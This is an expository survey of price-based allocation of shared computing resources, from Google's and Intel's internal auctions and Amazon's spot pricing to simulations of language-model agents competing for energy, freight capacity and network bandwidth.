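Stock exchanges and their supervisors charge for messages mainly to recover costs or discourage excess. Some operators of shared computers have gone further and let prices decide who may use the machines. In *Mirage*, Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) traced the idea to a futures market for time on Harvard's PDP-1, an early minicomputer. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed that researchers revived the idea every few years but that it had not caught on. Google, an Intel laboratory and Amazon have nevertheless put it into practice, with mixed results.

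### Google's internal auction

Google's engineering teams share clusters, large groups of computers at sites around the world. Operators of such systems usually set each team's quota by hand, which tends to leave some clusters overcrowded and others half empty. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google gave teams an internal currency, budget dollars, and let them trade quotas with the company and with each other. Each cluster had separate prices for processors, memory and disk space.

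A team's bid listed the bundles it would accept, such as 50 processors with matching memory in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. Software then ran what economists call a clock auction:

1. Each price starts at a minimum set by Google, the reserve price.
2. For each team, the software picks the cheapest acceptable bundle at the current prices, or nothing if even that bundle costs more than the team's maximum.
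3. If the teams together want more of a resource than there is, the software raises its price and repeats step 2. The auction ends when demand fits everywhere.

Suppose a crowded cluster has 50 processors for sale at a reserve price of $1.50 each, and an emptier one has 50 at $1. Three teams want 50 processors each. The first can use only the crowded cluster and will pay up to $4 per processor, the second also needs the crowded cluster but will pay at most $2, and the third can use either. The third team takes the emptier cluster at $1. The price in the crowded cluster rises to just over $2, at which point the second team drops out and the first buys the processors at that price. The second team can bid more next time or rebuild its software to run elsewhere.

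The auction is a form of price updating in which prices only go up. Excess demand during the auction does no harm, because nobody uses anything until the prices are final. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. But each team gets a whole bundle or nothing, so some capacity can go unsold. If two teams both offer exactly $1 for the last unit, both drop out and neither gets it. The auction also stops at the first prices where demand no longer exceeds supply, which may not give the most valuable allocation.

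Google set each resource's reserve price by multiplying its cost by a factor that was above 1 in overused clusters and rose most steeply as a cluster approached full use. This gave teams a reason to avoid crowded clusters even when few others were bidding.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Teams mostly bought space in underused clusters and sold space in overused ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, because moving would have meant reengineering their software. Each team knew its own cost of moving far better than a central planner could have. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in utilization, but without a control group, it is hard to say how much the auctions contributed.

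The teams also learned to bid strategically. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.09%, which suggests that teams were bidding close to the price they expected rather than the most they would pay. Some entered tiny bids, hoping nobody would compete. As price differences between resources grew, teams found more chances to profit from one auction to the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

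### How researchers gamed an auction

Unlike Google's teams, the research projects that shared 148 small wireless sensors at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley did not all belong to the same company. The sensors were mounted in the ceiling, and from December 2004 projects had to bid for time on them with a virtual currency, in a system called Mirage. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes the system's first four months, in which 11 projects used 312,148 sensor-hours.

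A bid might ask for any 32 sensors for 8 hours within the next two days. Every hour, the software ranked the bids by the amount offered per sensor-hour and, starting with the highest, accepted each one that still fit. Winners paid what they had offered. The highest offers per sensor-hour were about 10,000 times the lowest, and prices rose steeply before conference deadlines. These differences are a good argument for using prices, since an equal split would have ignored them. But users also gamed the system most before deadlines, and Ng and colleagues identified four tactics.

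The first two were mild. Everyone could see the current bids, so some users offered very little when there was no competition, and one often bid 1 or 2 units of currency. If a rival appeared, users could raise their bids until the one who valued the sensors most had won. In practice people bid once and perhaps changed their bid once more, so the auction could close on offers well below what the sensors were worth to them. AI agents could keep revising their bids without tiring, which might fix this problem, but they could also keep searching for better tactics.

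A third tactic was to request less time in order to get it sooner. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead. Before a deadline, users had already bought all of it, and only one new hour went on sale each hour. A user who wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 free hours to accumulate, while a user who wanted 16 could take them after 16, however little they offered. This gave everyone a reason to ask for less, and winning requests shrank to as little as two hours.

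On March 29, 2005, Mirage's operators responded by hiding the current bids and extending the window to 104 hours, but they required every booking to start within the first 72. The longest booking allowed was 32 hours, so long and short requests became eligible at the same time.

Within days, the user who had discovered the calendar trick found another. A rival had bid for all 97 sensors of the main type, and this user split a request for the same sensors into three bids.

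| Bid | Sensors | Hours | Total offer | Offer per sensor-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's bid | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| User's first bid | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| User's second bid | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| User's third bid | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The user's first bid outranked the rival's and won 40 sensors. The other users all needed 97, so none could use the remaining 57, and the same user bought those for 6 units, bringing the total to 136. An honest bid for all 97 sensors for four hours would have had to exceed 199 to outrank the rival.

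Ng and colleagues proposed several repairs. The software could search for the best combination of bids instead of accepting the highest first, each user could have only one bid open at a time, and a fee per bid would discourage users from bidding too low. A more thorough solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) method, in which each winner pays the value that others lose because it takes part. Bidding honestly is every user's best strategy within a VCG auction, but only if the software finds the best allocation exactly, which can take far too long when users bid on bundles. Even then, a user might do better by waiting for a later, cheaper auction.

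### Amazon's spot prices

In December 2009 Amazon began selling its idle cloud computers at a changing "spot" price. Customers named the most they would pay per hour and kept a machine until the price rose above that limit. Everyone paid the current price, even if their limit was higher. Amazon said the price reflected supply and demand.

For the early years, that seems to have been mostly untrue. Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, analyzed 64 price histories, mainly from the first half of 2010, and concluded that Amazon usually drew the price at random from a narrow band. They had several kinds of evidence:

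- Many types of machine in different regions had the same price band, measured as a fraction of Amazon's regular price. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce such a match.
- Use of three other clouds followed a clear weekly cycle, but the spot prices they tested had none.
- A simple random rule reproduced the prices. Each change was −0.7 times the previous change plus random noise, and the price had to stay within the band.

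Prices rose above the band only 2% of the time, and Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues think real bids determined them during those periods. The case is strong but circumstantial, because Amazon did not disclose its method. The likely explanation is that Amazon usually had more spare machines than customers wanted and did not want to sell them for almost nothing. A hidden minimum price is a reasonable way to avoid that. Agmon Ben-Yehuda told DCD, a data-center trade magazine, that the trouble was that people believed the official description and based research and business plans on it.

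The timing of price changes also let some customers get free computing time. In the first half of 2010, the price never changed again within an hour of a change, but it often did in the next half hour. If a price increase ended a customer's use partway through an hour, Amazon didn't charge for that partial hour. A customer who started a machine 31 minutes after a price change, with a price limit equal to the current price, therefore had about a 25% chance of getting free time, which averaged 45 minutes. Amazon later made the timing of changes less predictable.

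Amazon had promised to take a machine from a bidder only when the price rose above that bidder's limit. *The Price is (Not) Right* (Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues) explains how this promise tied the price to demand when machines were really scarce. If every spare machine was in use and someone made a higher bid, the lowest bidder had to lose a machine, so the price had to rise above the lowest bidder's limit.

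Customers soon learned to set limits far above what the machines were worth to them. This cost them nothing extra as long as others bid sensibly, because everyone paid only the current price. But when demand for one type of machine used up the supply, the price jumped to the $999.99 limit one customer had set, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market*. Steve Fox, who runs a reseller of Amazon's services, told DCD that bidding had become a "game of chicken" and that Amazon responded by capping prices at ten times the regular rate.

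### The end of bidding

Amazon stopped using bids for its spot machines in November 2017. In *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), AWS promised that prices would "adjust gradually based on long-term trends in supply and demand." Customers no longer had to set a maximum price. Chelupati and Pary wrote in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that Amazon also no longer took a machine away when someone else bid more. Over the 30 days before they wrote, it had interrupted fewer than 5% of spot machines on average.

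The new prices were easier to budget for but generally higher. In *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, George, Wolski and colleagues compared prices in the 90 days before and after the change and found increases for many, but not all, types of machine. DCD puts the average increase at between 37% and 61%. The comparison can't rule out that demand grew at the same time.

Customers also lost information, since the spot price no longer indicates when Amazon will interrupt a machine (*SpotLake*, 2022). Under the old rules, a customer could buy reliability by raising their price limit, or give many machines the same limit so that they all stopped together, which suits jobs that have to pause and restart as a unit. Wolski's group had written software that calculated what limit would keep a machine running for a day with 99% probability, but it stopped working after the change.

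Since 2017, Amazon's spot price has done little to keep use within capacity from one hour to the next. Amazon instead enforces a hard cap by taking machines back, and the price adjusts slowly. Google and Microsoft sold their interruptible machines in a similar way, at fixed prices. Irwin and colleagues think volatile prices probably led Amazon to drop the auction. Most customers seem to have preferred predictable prices to volatile ones, even though they could no longer tell from the price why some interruptions happened.

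### Flat rates and off-peak discounts for AI

AI companies sell computing capacity by the token or for a flat monthly fee. Under a flat fee, each additional request is free until the user reaches a usage limit. This works for people, who pause to read the answers and to sleep, but agents can send requests around the clock. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting its flat-rate subscriptions cover third-party agent tools, saying it had not built the subscriptions for the way such tools use its models. Additional requests were no longer free for some of the heaviest use, but the price still did not depend on how busy Anthropic's computers were.

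The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced higher prices for peak hours, which are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. It told customers in a June notice that these prices were meant to distribute resources better and make the service more stable, according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) gives different rates, starting August 17.

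| Price in yuan per million tokens of output | Peak | Off-peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V4 Pro, as announced in June | 12 | 6 |
| V4 Pro, from August 17 | 27 | 13.5 |
| V4 Flash, a cheaper model, from August 17 | 9 | 4.5 |

With V4 Pro, an agent that writes 10 million tokens saves 135 yuan, or about $20, by waiting until the evening. That saving could easily justify delaying a batch of routine work, but not an answer that someone is waiting for.

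Neither report includes figures on whether demand moved, and any such figures would need careful interpretation. The August off-peak rate was higher than the peak rate announced in June, so peak use might fall because everything had become more expensive. Office hours in the United States also fall entirely within the off-peak period, so many foreign customers get the discount without changing anything. Because the timetable is fixed, thousands of agents could start work at once at 6 p.m., as car chargers do when cheap electricity begins.

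### When services depend on one another

All of these systems sell machines or tokens, but an AI agent often needs several services that depend on shared components. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) examine when a market can allocate such services so that total value is as high as possible and no agent gains by misstating what a service is worth to it. The September 2026 version revises the claims of the March version.

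The answer depends on which services share which components. Suppose one machine processes images for services A and B, and another processes text for services B and C. Each machine can handle one task at a time. Three agents each want a different service. The first values A at 4, the second values B at 5, and the third values C at 4.

A rule that accepts the highest bid first, like Mirage's, serves the agent that wants B. That uses both machines, so the total value is 5, whereas serving A and C would be worth 8. The rule fails because the group of services that depend on one machine (A and B) overlaps with the group that depend on the other (B and C), and neither group contains the other. Lovén and colleagues call this a crossing. If B needed only the image machine, there would be no crossing, and the rule would correctly choose B and C, worth 9. Lovén and colleagues prove that accepting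 the highest bids first always finds the highest total value when every two groups are either separate or nested, provided that each task needs only one service.

The crossing also rewards dishonest bids. Suppose the software uses VCG payments with the simple rule. The agent that wants A would get nothing if it honestly bid 4. If it bids 6 instead, the rule serves A and then C. The other agents then get a value of 4 instead of the 5 they would have gotten without this agent, so it pays 1 for a service worth 4 to it.

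Clearing prices can still exist when there is a crossing. At a price of 3 per machine, A and C each cost 3 and are worth buying, while B costs 6 and isn't, so demand matches capacity. Lovén and colleagues show that clearing prices exist for several kinds of crossing structure, though not for all.

They then simulated up to 90 agents on a network of eight components. At high load, a single crossing made the simple rule miss the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds, while with no crossings it never missed. The loss was small, since even in the worst of 2,000 rounds the rule achieved 95.3% of the best possible value. The incentive to misreport is harder to dismiss, because agents could gain by misreporting at 13 of the 20 levels of competition tested, exactly those where the simple rule missed the best allocation.

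An intermediary can remove a crossing by bundling the components and selling a simpler service. In the simulation this restored exactness, but the market completed about a fifth less work at high load because the intermediary had to reserve capacity cautiously. This caution also reduced typical response times by 17%.

At medium load, the complicated market did better than a posted price in all six setups compared. At high load, a posted price that the operator adjusted each round according to demand did better in four of the six, by up to about 4% of the best attainable value. The comparison assumed honest bids. But because the market searched for prices by trial and error and did not use VCG payments, agents could manipulate it even without a crossing, usually by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. When capacity was very scarce, such misreporting benefited the agent in 94% of runs. A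 posted price avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on bids.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, and nobody has deployed the design. In a test with recorded workloads, the market achieved 90% of the best possible value on one agent's task, but only 56% on two combined recordings that shared a tool. The two workloads also differed in size, deadlines and other respects, so the shared tool may explain little of the gap.

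### What agents pay with

The proofs assume that an agent's tasks don't compete for the same budget, but real agents' tasks usually do. A limited budget is also needed for a price to restrain an agent that would otherwise buy at any price. Chun and colleagues similarly note that if users can easily get more virtual currency, they will always bid as much as they can, and the price becomes meaningless.

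Real money is the simplest limit, because the agent's owner loses whatever the agent spends and can't create more by opening another account. But bids in real money reflect wealth as well as need. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving every user the same starting amount of a virtual currency, so that rich and poor users' agents have equal purchasing power. How well that works depends on what else the currency can buy. The table applies several kinds of budget to the earlier example, in which three agents with values of log x, 2 log x and 5 log x share 16 units.

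| What the agents pay with | Small | Medium | Large | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real money, equally wealthy owners | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.98 |
| Real money, but the small agent's owner will pay four times as much for the same benefit | 5.8 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 13.82 |
| Equal credits that buy only this capacity and then expire | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 13.39 |
| Equal credits that equally wealthy owners can resell for money | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.98 |

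In the third row, the agents have no other use for their credits, so each spends them all and gets a third of the capacity, as it would under an equal quota without a price. Letting owners resell credits restores the best allocation and pays the small and medium agents' owners for giving up capacity. But if owners differ in wealth, resale also brings back the problem in the second row, although the poorer owners receive money for their credits.

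Credits can be useful without resale if agents can save them. Suppose two agents share 16 units a day for two days. The first values x units at 3 log x today and log x tomorrow, and the second values them at log x today and 3 log x tomorrow. If both get equal credits that last both days, each agent spends three-quarters of its credits on its busy day, without needing to know the other's schedule. It gets 12 units that day and 4 on the other, for a total value of 8.84, compared with 8.32 if it got 8 units each day.

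Mirage gave most projects 1,000 units of its currency to start with, and gave Intel's own projects 2,000. After each auction, the system divided the proceeds among all projects according to fixed shares, so projects that stayed away during busy periods built up savings for their own deadlines. A tax on savings then gradually returned every account to its starting balance. Without the tax, projects that rarely used the sensors could have accumulated most of the currency. In the first four months, one project used 36% of the sensor-hours, while seven of the 18 registered projects used none. But credits that shrink over time encourage owners to spend them on work that could have waited.

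Saving also does not help a user who needs capacity at a particular time and cannot risk losing an auction. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, which covers a sensor testbed and PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, reports that some users would not or could not accept that uncertainty. The remedy was a "buy-it-now" option at a higher price.

Equal endowments and free credits share two weaknesses that real money avoids. Someone who registers ten identities collects ten endowments, much as a program that opens ten connections gets ten shares under fair queueing. A ban on resale is also hard to enforce, because an owner with spare credits can run someone else's job in exchange for money. AI agents that can find each other and negotiate quickly would make such deals easier.

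## AI agents drawing on a shared resource with and without a price

Most of the bidders in Google's, Intel's and Amazon's markets were people. Researchers have also tested how groups of language-model agents use a shared resource, sometimes with a price and sometimes without.

### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) builds on GovSim, a 2024 test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. It examines how scarce the resource has to be before agents start to exhaust it, and whether they could have avoided doing so.

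In the simulation, four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and a demand of 10 kilowatt-hours at night. An agent that stored its whole surplus still needed another 2.75 kilowatt-hours, so the four together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve. They could switch off some of their demand or add their surplus to the reserve. When the reserve ran out, they had to use power from the utility grid, which they were instructed to limit.

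The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and renewed itself like a fish population. From a level of S, it gained this much each day:

r × S × (1 − S/60)

This gain is largest when the reserve is half full. With r at 0.611, the reserve gains 9.17 kilowatt-hours from a level of 30, but only 5.1 from a level of 10. Taking too much therefore reduces what the reserve can supply later. Real batteries don't work this way, so the experiment models shared resources that regrow, not energy storage.

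Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a note that heavy use of the reserve could reduce the group's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate, trade or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the reserve's renewal rate. When the 11 kilowatt-hours needed were 0.8 or 1.0 times the most the reserve could regain in a day, it stayed at least about half full with all three models tested. At 1.1 times, it fell below that level with every model, and at 1.2 times, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

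| At a scarcity ratio of 1.2 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in rounds 1–12, relative to the largest possible daily gain | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Average round in which the reserve ran out | 19.8 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| Average shortfall below half full | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| The same shortfall with more reasoning effort | 46% | 10% | 58% |

The requests overstate the net drain on the reserve because agents also added energy to it. Gemini's agents requested about 13.6 kilowatt-hours a round, more than the 11 they needed, presumably because they had put some of their surplus into the reserve and then asked for it back. More reasoning effort helped Gemini a great deal but made no clear difference to the other two models.

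The agents could have saved the reserve by taking slightly less. Leaving aside battery wear, the four together could have kept it half full by taking 9.17 kilowatt-hours a night instead of 11, which is 0.46 less for each agent, or under 5% of its demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed that restraint was feasible by calculating what a single planner with the same options would do. The planner never let the reserve fall below half full.

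They also calculated what four selfish but farsighted users would do, which depends on how much those users value the future. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, service ten rounds ahead is worth 60% of service now, and selfish users preserve the reserve. At 90%, it is worth 35%, and they drain the reserve about as badly as Grok did. The language models therefore acted like impatient users, although poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve renews itself would produce the same behavior. The models themselves bore the consequences, since 93% to 99% of their grid power came in the second half of the run.

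Each of the four users gets back a good part of what it leaves in the reserve, but with hundreds of users each would get back almost nothing, so farsightedness alone would restrain them less. A price would charge each user now for the later loss its use causes. In the calculations, a user loses half as much by switching off a kilowatt-hour of demand as by buying one from the grid. A user with those preferences would therefore switch off flexible demand as soon as the charge for using the reserve exceeded half the cost of grid power, even if it ignored later rounds. The experiment didn't include a charge, so it is unknown whether these models would have responded that way.

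### Too many requests for a fixed capacity

Other experiments use a resource that is not used up but can serve only a few agents at a time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) adapts the El Farol problem, a puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In the main comparison, four agents each decide every round whether to request a unit from a system that can supply two. They know the limit and the number of requests in recent rounds, but cannot communicate.

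Larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If every agent had flipped a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson argue that more capable agents reason alike and therefore act alike, which causes overload.

The coin flip is a demanding standard, however, because the scoring rewards agents for behavior that causes overload. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit when there is no overload or holds back when there is overload. Otherwise it loses a point. Suppose three agents request a unit every round and the fourth never does. The three lose every round, but any one of them that held back would still lose, because the overload would end. The fourth wins every round, so it has no reason to join them. Permanent overload is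 therefore a Nash equilibrium.

There is also an equilibrium in which all four agents choose at random. Each requests a unit about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would in this equilibrium, and only the larger models did worse.

Even the larger models' result is uncertain. Model size may not explain the gap, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. The figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a behavioral group whose members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average.

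The prompts seem to have mattered more than model size. In runs with one unit and three agents, all on larger models, the system was overloaded in 25% of rounds when the prompt described every agent as cautious and in 89% when it described them all as optimistic. Caution also had a drawback. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents rarely requested anything, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

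Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven agents built on old and very small models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT). Each model predicted the next number of requests from the recent ones, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability that the agent would make a request. Using different models and letting agents adjust to their results increased overload when the system could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but brought it close to zero when the system could serve more.

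Johnson also programmed some agents to form groups with similar agents. This reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was plentiful. The comparison favored the simplest population, because Johnson set its agents to make random requests at exactly the rate that matched the capacity. "Intelligence" here means variety and simple learning rules, so the study provides little evidence on whether a stronger language model would overload a system more often.

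The argument about agents acting alike holds whatever their intelligence. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total requests is

N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 agents each independently make a request with a probability of one half, the average is 50 requests and the standard deviation is 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between the agents' choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5, so an operator that wants a margin of two standard deviations needs capacity for 83 requests instead of 60. A price can lower the average, but it doesn't make the agents' choices less alike, and it can make them more alike if the agents all react to it in the same way.

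### An overcrowded marketplace

Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas tested a price directly in a simulation, described in March 2026 in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. In it, customers look for contractors, whose attention is the scarce resource. An agent can contact many more contractors than a person would, at almost no cost to its owner, but each message uses some of a contractor's capacity to reply.

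When every customer used an agent, contractors received five times as many requests. The share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and total welfare, net of costs, fell by 88%. If contractors had kept answering the same number of requests, the share would have fallen only to about 10%. Instead, they answered roughly 80% fewer requests than before, a drop that resembles the Internet's congestion collapse in 1986.

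Krishnan and Imas then added money and an exchange, so that agents could show how strongly they wanted a match. This recovered most of the lost welfare. But the essay gives no formula for the price, so it is unclear whether it rose with congestion or who received the money. The exchange also changed how agents found each other. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors, a million pairs could exchange messages, but a central exchange needs messages from only the 2,000 participants. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the central meeting place. Limiting each customer to a few messages might also have helped, and a comparison with such a limit would show how much the price added.

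It is also unclear how much of the behavior came from language models. Customers' preferences were lists of six numerical weights, and a match required both sides' values to pass a threshold, neither of which needs a language model. The clearest role Strange Loop Canon describes for a language model is reading customers' written descriptions to work out what they wanted. The essay doesn't say whether language models made any decisions in the crowded market, so the result is better evidence about cheap messages than about how AI agents respond to prices.

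### Freight prices that rise with demand

In the main experiments of Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, language models made all the choices. Fifty agents each had one load to ship every day for 30 days and ranked three of up to 20 trucking companies. A load went to the agent's first choice if that company had room, and otherwise to the second or third. If all three were full, the load was not shipped.

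Each company adjusted its price once a day:

new price = old price × (1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / capacity − 1))

A company asked to carry twice its capacity raised its price by 10% the next day, and one asked to carry half its capacity lowered its price by 5%. Prices had a floor slightly above cost and a ceiling of 1.5. A hard cap on each company's daily load kept use within the limit, so the price only had to move demand from full trucks to empty ones.

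The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the first day, they crowded onto the same few companies. When the agents ran on GPT and could choose from all 20 companies, 14 to 37 of the 50 agents made the most popular company their first choice, depending on the run. All three models had the same favorite when given the same set of companies, so mixing models among the agents did not clearly spread demand.

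The concentration of demand fell steadily over the first week and then leveled off. In one run, the favorite's price reached the ceiling within 13 days, and the favorite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes to a half and a fifth of their normal speed to see how much of this the price caused.

| Speed of price changes | Favorite's share of first choices on day 2 | On day 30 |
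| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 23% | 15–17% |
| Half | 30% | 15–17% |
| One-fifth | 41% | 15–17% |

They conclude that the capacity limits spread the demand and the price determined how quickly this happened. That is plausible, because if a company rejected an agent's load and no other company took it, the agent could see the failure in its history. Rejected loads also gave less popular companies business and customer ratings. But even the prices that adjusted most slowly could rise considerably in a month, and no run had fixed prices, so the experiment can't show what the limits would have achieved alone.

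The average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and their net benefit halved, even though the companies together could carry 30% more than the expected demand. One likely reason is that a load rejected by several companies counted as demand at each of them. The opposite error occurred on the Texas grid in 2021, when measured demand left out customers without power.

How strongly the agents responded to price depended on their instructions. In the last week of one run, agents told to put cost first paid an average of 0.50, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48, just under the ceiling. An operator using a price to reduce demand therefore has to consider both what owners have told their agents to value and which model they use.

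Showing each company's remaining capacity for the day alongside the price worked better than showing the price alone. It lowered the three most popular companies' combined share of first choices by about a third and raised the shippers' net benefit from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit shipped. More loads reached their destinations, so the shippers' gain did not come entirely at the companies' expense. The price reflected the previous day's demand, while the capacity figure changed with every booking, so agents could see which companies still had room on their trucks. Where an operator can measure spare capacity continuously, showing it next to a price that changes slowly is an easy improvement.

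### Whether agents compare offers

A price can direct agents to spare capacity only if they look for cheaper offers. Microsoft researchers and colleagues tested whether agents do this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market for restaurant meals and home repairs. Agents for 100 customers could search among 300 businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customers' agents were told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

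Every model tested chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some tests. The models almost never chose the third offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which could lead businesses to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

This bias doesn't prove that the agents ignored prices. In a related test of whether search position mattered, the businesses were identical. If the offers here were also identical, taking the first one did the customer no harm. Customer welfare is better evidence because it depends on what the customer received and paid. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare, which requires choosing the cheapest suitable business, so they could take price into account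 when they had a few good options.

Most agents did worse with more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that poor matches give an agent more irrelevant text to read and make it more likely to receive a bad early offer, which it then accepts.

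The study also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so these numbers may not hold for today's best agents. The freight and energy experiments used newer models, but mostly small versions, which owners running thousands of agents may well use to save money.

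The first-offer bias matters more when several providers sell capacity than when one operator posts a single price and an agent only has to decide how much to buy. With several providers, a fast one could keep its customers while charging more than its rivals. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them to the agent together. The test of search results gives some reason to expect this to work, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses regardless of list position. But Qwen3-4b chose the third business 57% to 67% of the time, so a marketplace that serves small models would also have to vary the order.

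## AI agents bidding for network capacity

In the freight experiment, trucking companies posted prices and the agents chose among them. Under a rule that Kelly proposed for data networks in 1997, each agent instead names a payment, and the payments together determine the price. In 2026, researchers found that language-model agents using this rule could work together to push the price down when their instructions suggested it.

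### Dividing capacity in proportion to payments

Under Kelly's mechanism, each agent's share of the capacity equals its share of the total payment. The price per unit is the total payment divided by the capacity. If the three agents sharing 16 units pay 1, 2 and 5, the price is 8/16 = 0.5 and they get 2, 4 and 10 units, which is the best division.

Price-takers in that example would choose these payments. An agent that values x units at 5 log x buys 5/p units at a price of p, so it pays 5 whatever the price. With other value functions, the right payment depends on the price, so agents may need several rounds to find it. Once no price-taker wants to change its payment, the next unit is worth the same to every agent that buys any, so the division gives the highest total value.

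Under proportional allocation, total use cannot exceed capacity, even while agents are still adjusting. If everyone doubles their payments, the price doubles and the shares stay the same. The rule needs only one number from each agent, whereas the VCG method needs a complete value function. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) reports that several distributed computing systems have used the rule to divide their resources. Unlike packet loss, which acts as a price on the Internet, these payments can cost the agent's owner real money.

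### The cost of strategic bidding

A strategic user knows that a higher payment also raises the price of the capacity it already gets, so it pays less than a price-taker would. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent with a positive share satisfies

value of one more unit × (1 − share of capacity) = price

An agent with a tiny share of the capacity behaves almost like a price-taker, while an agent with half the capacity bids as if each additional unit were worth half its real value.

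Suppose two agents share one unit of capacity, and the whole unit is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second. The best division gives everything to the first, for a total value of 2. At the equilibrium the first gets two-thirds and the second one-third, because each agent's value multiplied by the other's share then equals the price of 2/3 (2 × 1/3 and 1 × 2/3). The total value is 4/3 + 1/3, or 5/3, which is 83% of the maximum.

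Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that the equilibrium always keeps at least three-quarters of the best total value. They first show that the loss is greatest when each user values every unit equally. Suppose the keenest user values the whole capacity at 1 and gets a share of d. The price is then 1 − d. In the worst case many tiny users share the rest, and because they hardly affect the price, the capacity must be worth about 1 − d to each of them. The total value is

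d + (1 − d)²

which is smallest when d is one-half, where it equals three-quarters.

The proof assumes that no quantity has a negative value, so it doesn't cover the logarithms in the three-agent example. If all three agents in that example bid strategically, the total value falls only from 14.98 to 14.79, but the price falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Strategic bidding can therefore distort the price much more than the division of capacity.

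The guarantee is weaker under other conditions. If the operator can add capacity at a cost, the loss can reach about 34%, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*. If agents have limited budgets, the 2015 analysis guarantees only about 38% of the best value, counting each agent's value only up to its budget, though actual results may be much better. A lone bidder has no best payment, since any amount above zero buys all the capacity.

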